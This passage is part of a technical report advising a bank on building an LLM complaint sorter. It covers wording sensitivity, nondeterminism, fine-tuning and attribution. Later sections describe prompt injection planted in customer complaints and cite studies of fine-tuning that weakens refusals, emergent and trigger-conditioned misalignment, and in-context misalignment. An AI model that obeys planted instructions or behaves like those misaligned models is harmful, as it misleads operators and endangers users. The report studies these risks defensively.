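Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer to case $i$ under wording $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. For each complaint in the table, 4 of the 10 pairs of wordings have one correct answer and one wrong one, so each complaint and the whole set score 0.4. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard an average below 0.1 as robust. Their measure misses a complaint that moves from one wrong queue to another, so the bank should also count changes of queue.

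Zhuo and colleagues also found that models were more sensitive to wording when they were less confident of the right answer. Adding examples to the prompt reduced this sensitivity in four sizes of Qwen1.5, and the first example helped most. This gives the bank a reason to include a few examples even if they don't raise average accuracy, although their order then becomes another source of variation.

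### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Early results made models look extremely fragile. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift the accuracy of Llama-2-13B by up to 76 points. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) cites this result.

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this apparent fragility comes from how researchers score the answers. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often count the most probable permitted answer as the model's choice instead of letting it write a response. This can misrepresent a model that would have given the right answer in a full sentence. On other tests, a program looks for an exact phrase and marks a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently.

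Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options, Gemma-2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when Gemma-2 wrote out its answers and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each one matched the correct answer. On maths problems, scoring rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave about as little variation as the model judge did.

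This is good evidence that the largest swings were partly an illusion, but weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time, and only 52% of the hardest science questions were. Averages can therefore barely change even when the template determines whether about a quarter of the questions are answered correctly, though testing 12 templates gives each question many chances to get a different result.

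If the bank's software can't read the model's answer, the complaint won't reach the right place, so the bank also can't dismiss strict scoring as an artefact. It should run the test through that software.

### Evidence from 2026

More recent studies conflict on how much wording matters, mostly because they tested different tasks. In the study closest to complaint sorting, *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by how far current technology could automate them. They had GPT-5.4 reword the long instructions three times, keeping every threshold and rule, and ran each version on 1,000 work tasks.

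Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested models that score other models' answers. They used five models, 12 datasets and five wordings of each question, such as "Is the response understandable?" and "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

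$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40.

Two further studies asked models for lists. Jack and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web and recommend products, in about 6,000 runs with reworded prompts and 6,000 with identical prompts. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of statistics and asked for the top 20 genes, running each prompt ten times. Both studies measured the overlap between two lists as the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Two lists of five products that share three would score 3/7, or 0.43.

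| Study | Measure | Identical prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, work tasks | agreement on whether technology can take over a meaningful share | not reported | 84.3% to 88.7% |
| Subasic and colleagues, judging answers | kappa | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Jack and colleagues, products | overlap | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Riasat, genes: GPT-5.2 | overlap | close to 1 | 0.74 |
| Riasat, genes: Gemini 3 | overlap | close to 1 | 0.08 |
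| Riasat, genes: Claude Opus 4.5 | overlap | close to 1 | 1.00 |

The *Atlas* result is fairly reassuring for a sorter with written definitions. Most of the changes were to a neighbouring level on a four-level scale, and 96% to 98% of labels stayed within one level. But between 11% and 16% of tasks switched between yes and no on the yes-or-no question. As an illustration, that rate would move 1,100 to 1,600 of the bank's complaints to a different queue every day. It's unclear how many of the changes came from the wording, because there is no baseline from rerunning the same prompt.

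The model judges were much less consistent than people. Subasic and colleagues gave the same rewordings to human annotators, whose kappa was 0.80. The models were more consistent when the question had a clear criterion. Their kappa was 0.69 for checking whether a source supports an answer, but 0.28 for rating the overall quality of a response. This difference suggests the bank should define each queue by facts in the complaint, such as whether the customer authorised the payment, and avoid terms like "serious" or "complex".

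Even identical prompts produced lists that overlapped by only 50% to 61%, partly because product recommendation has no single right answer. Changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" (CRM is software for managing customers) or turning a question into a request roughly halved the overlap. A rewording could also lead the search tool to different web pages. Setting the models to reason for longer made almost no difference. Jack and colleagues report an even lower overlap, 0.135, for rewordings that add a country or a type of buyer. Those differences shouldn't count as instability, because a buyer in Germany may need different products from one in the UK.

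The gene study has a similar weakness. Riasat acknowledges that one of its two wordings emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so Gemini 3 may have given different answers because it was following different instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same list for both wordings, but it found none of the right genes in three other tests with known answers.

Alkaeed's healthcare study varied the description of the patient but kept the instructions the same, using medical exam questions and older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The models mostly handled synonyms but often failed when the sentences were reordered. In one case, reordering changed the diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs. Alkaeed also lists earlier results in which irrelevant sentences lowered performance by 20% for Llama-2-7B and 38% for Mistral, while GPT-4 was steadier.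 Current models may do better, but the distinction matters to the bank because it can keep its own instructions constant, while customers will always describe the same problem in different words. Staff could reword 50 complaints and check whether any of the answers change.

If wording affects the answers, the bank can ask the question in several wordings and combine the results. Subasic and colleagues found that doing this selectively gave 86% of the benefit of using all five wordings, and cost about twice as much as a single prompt rather than five times as much. A complaint that gets different answers is probably borderline, so the bank might send it to a person.

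### Why identical prompts get different answers

The simplest cause is deliberate randomness. A model gives each possible next token a raw score $\ell_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j / T}}$$

A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and at zero the software always picks it. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39, about as low as rewording made it at a temperature near zero. A sorter should therefore normally run at zero if the service allows it. A fixed seed makes the random choices repeatable but, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it doesn't remove the numerical differences that remain at temperature zero.

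Those differences come from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it rounds each result to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A common explanation is that the many parts of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this isn't the main cause. Its researchers repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, and the results were identical down to the last digit. But when they processed a row of numbers alone and then together with 2,047 others, the results for that row differed. The amount of other work was what mattered,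 and on a shared server it changes all the time:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because processing them together is faster.
2. The routines that do the arithmetic split up long sums in different ways depending on the size of the batch.
3. A different split changes the order of the additions, so the rounded scores change slightly.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the change can put the other one on top.
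5. The model then continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

The answer to a complaint can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service. The bank should spread its reruns over busy and quiet hours, since five reruns in the same minute may not reveal the effect.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's top-scoring token. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), all among the 4% of positions where the two highest scores were closest.

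Such a low rate hardly affects a one-word answer but adds up over a long one. As an illustration, if every token independently had a 0.2% chance of changing, a single-token answer would change about once in 500 complaints, while a 300-token explanation would have about a 45% chance of changing somewhere. A reasoning model writes a lot before it answers, so it has more chances to diverge, though it may still choose the same queue.

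Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that a test can miss the problem because of the length of its texts. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size they tried, but with 256 tokens it changed the gap between the leading scores at more than half of the positions. The bank should therefore test with complaints of realistic and varied length.

### Removing rerun variation

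The most direct remedy is to make the routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published routines that do this. According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs without these routines and 1,000 identical outputs with them.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the fix slowed the model by about 61.5% in its first version and 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on a server, built it into their software. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a faster approach, in which the server generates text at full speed, checks it against a repeatable calculation and redoes the parts that differ.

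More precise arithmetic also reduces variation from run to run. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens with 32-bit numbers, compared with 45 and 320 in two common 16-bit formats. Using 32-bit numbers takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

All of these remedies require control of the server. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use them, but one that buys answers from a commercial service depends on what the provider offers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of graphics chips also affect outputs, so moving to new hardware can change some answers. A server that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still answer a paraphrase differently.

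### Whether fine-tuning makes answers more stable

Choi tested whether ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to wording. The task was to decide whether a passage answers a search query. Choi used LoRA to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on 10,000 query-passage pairs, always with the same instruction, then tested them with ten wordings not used in training. The score measures how close to the top of a list a model ranks the relevant passages, converted here to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the score's standard deviation across the ten wordings.

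| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, short training instruction | After, detailed training instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| 4 billion | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| 8 billion | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |

Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity to wording by 67% to 71% in the smallest model and by 54% to 57% in the mid-sized one. Before training, the smallest model scored 20.0 with its worst wording and 47.5 with its best. After training with the short instruction, its scores ranged from 48.0 to 55.5.

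For the largest model, neither change was clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions was statistically reliable and appeared in all three training runs. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, though not a statistically reliable one, and Mistral-7B did not. So fine-tuning can make a model that is sensitive to wording more stable, but it helps less if the model is already stable. Choosing a larger model had much the same effect as fine-tuning. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model was slightly less sensitive to wording than the tuned 4-billion-parameter one and had a similar average score.

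The measured effect also depended on the scoring method. Choi tested the 8-billion-parameter model on a second task, judging whether products match a search. When the model wrote its answers, fine-tuning raised sensitivity from 1.21 points to 1.41 or 1.71, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, sensitivity went from 1.36 to 1.19 or 1.38. Bad formatting can't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels. The result supports Hua and colleagues' warning about scoring, but here the written answers varied more after training, the reverse of what they found for Gemma-2.

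Training a model on one format doesn't necessarily help it with others. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote exam questions as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Before fine-tuning, GLM4-9B got 12.1% of the questions right in all four formats. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions alone barely changed that figure, while training on all four formats raised it to 19.6%. Rewriting only 30% of the training questions often gave most of the gain. If the bank's complaints arrive as emails, web forms and phone transcripts, its training file should contain all three.

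For a tuned sorter that receives only the complaint, instruction sensitivity is irrelevant, since there is no instruction to reword. It still has to cope with customers' different ways of writing, and it's still subject to batch effects. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce those through fine-tuning as well, by adding a penalty whenever the two leading tokens had similar scores:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\big)$$

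$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the two highest scores, $m$ is the target gap between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On maths problems, the share of outputs that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Near-ties became rarer, but those that remained could still flip. Changing the server's arithmetic removes the problem without retraining the model, so it seems the better choice for anyone who controls the server.

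Fine-tuning also adds variation between training seeds, which prompting lacks. In Choi's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a single wording had a standard deviation of up to 2.0 points across three seeds, more than its sensitivity to wording before training. Fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce a model exactly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites studies in which numerical differences alone during training caused about as much variation as a new seed.

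This variation arises only in training, so it doesn't keep changing a tuned model already in service. But the choice of seed still decides which queue some customers' complaints go to. The bank can measure how many by training the sorter with five seeds, running all five models on the same 1,000 complaints and counting the complaints that the models don't all send to the same queue.

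## Ignored instructions and the side effects of fine-tuning

A classifier that gives consistent answers can still fail in other ways. A prompted model sometimes ignores an instruction in its prompt, and a fine-tuned model can get worse at things its training data didn't cover, including refusing harmful requests.

### Too many rules at once

The bank's prompt is short, but prompts tend to grow because each misdirected complaint is a reason to add another rule. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, such as a word range, a compulsory last sentence and lists of words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule, based on 160 essays per model at each number of rules.

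| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Some of this decline would occur even if the rules didn't affect one another. A model that follows each rule with probability $q$, independently of the others, follows all $N$ with probability $q^N$. Sonnet 5's score with 10 rules implies a $q$ of about 99.4%, which would give 77% with 40 rules. It scored 24%, so the rules seem to interfere with one another. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found the same in older models with far fewer rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when it had five other rules to follow.

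The bank could probably use more than 40 rules, because most sorting rules don't apply to a given complaint, whereas essay rules compete for space in the same text. But it can't rely on layout to help, since Eliav found no reliable advantage for headings and bullet points over plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt (the part a service's operator writes for all users) to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

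Rules can also make a model worse at its main task. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that accept images as well as text. The two best, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 36.2% for overall adherence to the system prompt. Adding a system prompt cut Opus 4.7's task score from 83.1 to 52.4. The bank should therefore check that each new group of rules raises accuracy on the bank's own complaints, and delete any group that doesn't.

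### Long conversations

In 2025, Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. According to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), performance was 39% lower on average when the requirements arrived over several messages than when they came all at once.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in 17 models on three sets of medical questions. Presenting the possible answers one after another instead of together reduced both accuracy and how often the models held back from a wrong suggestion, by up to 30% on average and 65% for some models. Models that had at first declined to answer also accepted right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, so they weren't simply responding to better information.

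The cause is disputed. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models keep their ability in long conversations but misread what users want when they explain it in pieces. These studies measure task success more than whether models keep following a standing instruction. *One Battle After Another* (2025) comes closer to measuring the latter. In a small test with 50 samples, removing the system prompt that set out the task lowered Gemini 3 Pro's performance most, while Llama 4 did about 2% better on one measure without it.

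The bank can mostly avoid the problem by starting a new prompt for each complaint. If a chat assistant collects the details over several messages, the bank's software can combine them into one text before sorting the complaint.

### Text that contradicts the rule

Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in a document or web page. This order matters because outsiders can plant instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a customer could include a sentence in a complaint that is addressed to the model instead of the bank's staff.

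In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In some, the user asked for something the system prompt forbade. In others, a tool such as an email reader returned text containing an instruction the user hadn't given. The models followed the higher-priority instruction 84.6% of the time when it conflicted with a user's request and 69.6% of the time when it conflicted with tool text. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses, but their controls are reassuring because the models succeeded in 97% to 98% of cases without a conflict.

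Stronger wording helped, up to a point:

| Wording | Against users | Against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with no warning | 78.3 | 63.4 |
| Short warning added | 93.2 | 69.3 |
| Strictest version | 85.0 | 76.2 |

The strictest version against users also required a scripted refusal, so the score may be lower only because some models worded their refusals differently.

Resistance varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in the test, while Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4%. Resistance also varied by type of instruction. Models refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but kept the required form or language of their answer only 49.8% of the time. A sorter's whole output is one word in a required form, so the bank should test whether the model it plans to use keeps to that form when its input contains planted instructions.

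### Why a rule in the prompt is not a constraint

A rule in the prompt is part of the text $x$ in $p(y \mid x; \theta)$, so it changes the probabilities, but no separate step checks the answer against the rule. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a rule can make a forbidden answer very unlikely but not impossible.

The model in effect weighs the rule against the rest of the prompt, as in Tong and colleagues' odds formula. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses the same kind of calculation, and its starting odds are the model's tendency before it receives the prompt. Suppose the bank's rule brings the odds of compliance to 99 to 1, and a planted sentence divides those odds by 20 (illustrative figures). The odds fall to about 5 to 1, so the model breaks the rule about one time in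 six.

This account is simplified, but it predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour well in experiments where examples in the prompt led the model to adopt a persona. The change was slow at first and then sudden. A model might likewise keep following a rule through many additions to a prompt, then stop after a small one.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a rule either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three failures in reasoning models. The model can miss an instruction, give priority to the wrong one, or work out the right priority and then write an answer that doesn't follow it.

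Software outside the model can impose real constraints. If $Y$ is the list of four queues, the software can set the probability of every other answer to zero and rescale the rest:

$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x; \theta)}{\sum_{y' \in Y} p(y' \mid x; \theta)} \quad \text{for } y \in Y$$

The sorter then cannot produce a fifth queue or a paragraph of advice, whatever a complaint contains, but it can still choose the wrong queue. Ordinary code can prevent some of those errors, for example by sending every complaint about an account under investigation to Fraud, regardless of the model's answer. But code can only enforce conditions it can check, and checking whether the customer authorised a payment usually requires someone or something to interpret the complaint.

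The same approach works for actions. McCauley and colleagues found that models obeyed a rule against using any tools only 53.2% of the time. An operator who wants no tool use can leave all tools disconnected. These safeguards work equally well for a fine-tuned sorter, which also has to read text from outsiders.

### Forgetting and weakened safety training

Fine-tuning on complaints lowers the loss on complaints, but that loss doesn't reward keeping the model's other abilities. The model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that improves how it sorts complaints can make it worse at something else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. The slight decline in translation that Bornschein and colleagues found may be a mild case of the same effect.

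A model fine-tuned for sorting can lose its ability to write French and still sort well. Such losses matter more if the bank also wants the model to draft replies. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the bank can use the added weights for sorting and switch them off for other work.

Refusing harmful requests is also a learned behaviour that further training can weaken. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on school maths, computer code and film reviews labelled positive or negative. Afterwards, the models complied with harmful requests more often. The film reviews are the worrying case for the bank because labelling them is much like sorting complaints.

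*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, which would make its effects easy for fine-tuning to disturb. Earlier work summarised in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that training examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage to safety.

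Checking each training example for harmful content doesn't solve the problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on behaviour that was appropriate in one setting, then tested them in a setting where it was wrong. The share of bad answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. The tests looked for the kind of transfer that the training was likely to cause, so they probably overstate the risk from an ordinary dataset.

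### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 programming requests with insecure code. The tuned model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) regards this comparison as defining the phenomenon.

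Later work has helped explain emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on wrong advice in eight fields, including car maintenance and personal finance. Correct advice in the same fields didn't cause it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned model behaved worst on questions that the original model represented internally as similar to the training data. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that documents written by people didn't reliably cause it, while artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

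These findings are fairly reassuring for a bank that trains on real complaints with correct labels, but *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) is less so. It used training answers that were false but harmless, in maths, trivia, cooking and sports. In maths, misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The effect was stronger when the model had given the training answers a lower probability before training. A bank whose queue names contradict their ordinary meaning might be training on something similar, although the experiment didn't test queue labels. Renaming the queues would be an easy precaution.

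Further training on harmless examples can hide a model's misbehaviour without removing it. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misbehaviour completely with 200 such examples, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that it could return when a question resembled the training data. They trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers in a code format. Even 10,000 harmless examples after training on insecure code did not fully remove the effect. Tests of a tuned model should therefore include questions that resemble its training data.

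### Broad misbehaviour from examples in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmful examples in a prompt can cause the same kind of broad misbehaviour without any change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what triggers it in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, presented either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, and then asked it unrelated questions. On the 35 questions furthest in topic from the advice, the results differed greatly between the two versions, as the last two rows of this table show.

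| Change | Comparison | Misaligned answers, comparison | Misaligned answers, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning GPT-4o with 20% insecure code, then asking in a code format | same tuned model, ordinary questions | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuning on false maths answers | less wrong or no false answers | 4% | over 60% |
| Eight finance examples in a prompt | same advice as documents | 1.1% | 28.6% |
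| Eight sports examples in a prompt | same advice as documents | 1.4% | 31.4% |

The effects are broadly similar in size, but the comparison is rough because none of the studies in the table tried both methods on the same model. The rates also depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for a bad answer, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

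The effect of examples also depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect in Grok 4.1 and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. When a user's message told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, between 40% and 56% of its answers were misaligned. A system prompt that labelled the material as untrusted evidence cut this to zero, though the researchers didn't test attacks designed to get round that instruction. Examples in a prompt are also easier to deal with than weights, because an operator can read all eight and delete them.

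### Whether unchanged weights make prompting safer

A prompted model keeps the weights its developers tested before release, and the argument that this makes prompting safer is partly right. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured what a system prompt changes by giving 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, such as ones that emphasised answering, refusing or asking for clarification.

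Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests it refuses by mistake. The researchers separated two quantities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

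The choice of model had a very large effect on $d'$, and the system prompt had a small one. The prompt mattered more for $c$, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 under those that emphasised refusing. If $d'$ is 2.4, for example, that difference in $c$ raises correct refusals from 74% to 82% and mistaken ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also produced more refusals without reliably improving $d'$. The evidence is weaker for the three leading commercial models, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

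A developer's tests are therefore useful evidence of how well a prompted model can tell safe requests from unsafe ones. They are weaker evidence of how often it will refuse under the bank's prompt, and very weak evidence of whether it will follow the bank's own rules. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) formalises the effect of context as a shift from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, the model's behaviour with no earlier context, to $p(y \mid x, c)$, its behaviour after some context $c$ has built up. Even if the weights are identical, a test without the context doesn't establish how the model will behave with it.

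Fine-tuning makes the developer's tests even less applicable, because it changes the model's parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$, and even the model's ability to separate safe from unsafe requests needs testing again. Prompting has a safety advantage because it preserves more of the existing evidence and is easy to reverse, but the bank still has to test its finished prompt.

For the complaint sorter, a fixed list of labels probably matters more than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. A model that can output only four queue names cannot give a customer dangerous advice, and its remaining errors are complaints sent to the wrong queue. If the bank later lets the same model write replies, it should first test the complete system on harmful and harmless requests, including some that look like complaints.

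## Explaining why the model gave a particular answer

Anyone can read a prompt to see what the model was told, but that doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. If a customer asks why a complaint went to Fraud, the bank can point to the line in the prompt that puts Fraud ahead of the other queues. But the model might have chosen Fraud without that line, and the line doesn't show how the weights turned the text into a queue name.

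### Removing one part at a time

The most direct way to find out what moved an answer is to take something out of the prompt and run the model again. With instructions $I$, a set of examples $E$ and a complaint $x$, the influence of example $i$ on the answer $y$ is

$$\text{influence}_i = p(y \mid I, E, x) - p(y \mid I, E \setminus \{i\}, x)$$

Suppose the bank's prompt has five examples, and the third is "Somebody has taken out a loan in my name", labelled Fraud. For the complaint about a card payment the customer never made, the model gives Fraud a probability of 0.82. Without the third example, the probability falls to 0.47, so its influence is 0.35 (illustrative figures). Testing all five examples takes six runs and costs less than a cent at Luna's prices. The same test works on a line of the instructions or on words in the complaint.

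The bank needs the model's probabilities for this test. If the provider returns only the answer, the test may show no effect, because Fraud at 0.47 could still be the most probable of the four queues. As *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out, a measure that only records right or wrong makes every part look either critical or irrelevant.

A large drop also doesn't show what about the example mattered. Taking out example 3 removes its text and label, leaves the prompt with one fewer Fraud answer, and moves the later examples forward. Models often do nearly as well when the examples have random labels, so the bank shouldn't assume that the model learned from the pairing of this text with this label. The bank can test that by changing only the label.

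### Examples that overlap or combine

Removal tests go wrong when two parts of a prompt do the same job. Suppose the bank adds a sixth example, "Someone opened a credit card using my details", also labelled Fraud (illustrative figures again):

| Fraud examples in the prompt | Probability of Fraud |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.47 |
| Loan example only | 0.82 |
| Credit card example only | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.83 |

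Removing one example at a time now gives the loan example an influence of 0.02 and the credit card example 0.01. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.36, so it would be wrong to conclude from the individual scores that neither matters. The loan example's score fell from 0.35 even though its text didn't change.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging an example's effect over every order in which the bank could have added the examples. The loan example raises the probability by 0.35 if it comes first and by 0.02 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.185. The credit card example gets 0.175, and the two add up to the full 0.36. The drawback is that the calculation needs a prompt for every possible combination of examples, which means 1,024 prompts for ten examples and over a billion for thirty. *DemoShapley* (2024) applies the idea to choosing prompt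 examples.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) scores each part of a prompt by the information it adds to the rest. Exact duplicates each score zero under this formula, even though Sengupta and colleagues compare the method to getting the same directions from two people and say the first person should get the credit. The scores may be useful for trimming a prompt, but they are a poor answer to a customer who asks what the decision was based on.

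Parts can also matter only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words count both "never" and "fails" as positive, although only the pair is positive. The bank's complaint has a similar problem. Deleting "never" from "a card payment I never made" leaves an ordinary payment, so the word gets a high score. But "never" doesn't indicate fraud by itself, since a customer who has "never missed a payment" isn't reporting any.

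### Removing many parts at once

Removing examples one by one gets expensive in a long prompt. With 1,000 examples it takes 1,001 runs, or about $150 for a single complaint at Luna's prices (illustrative). Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, get by with far fewer:

1. Split the prompt into parts, such as sentences or examples.
2. Make a few dozen shortened prompts, giving each part an even chance of staying in.
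3. Run the model on each one and record the probability of its original answer.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the parts that are present.
5. Use each part's weight in the formula as its score.

If $v_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is present and 0 when it is not, the formula is

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The fitting method pushes most of the weights $w_i$ to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one case, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. On two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat other common methods, including removing sentences one at a time. It also ranked a planted instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, so the bank could use it to investigate a suspicious answer.

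Random removal helps with duplicates, since about a quarter of the shortened prompts lack both copies. But the formula only adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a pair like "never fails". Kang and colleagues' method can represent such pairs in inputs of up to about 1,000 parts, and it reproduces a model's behaviour about 20% better than single-part scores. With their settings, an input that long takes tens of thousands of runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs needn't grow with the length of the prompt if the model's output is stable enough, but its method estimates one-at-a-time scores and has the same trouble with duplicates.

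### Whether the answer came from the prompt at all

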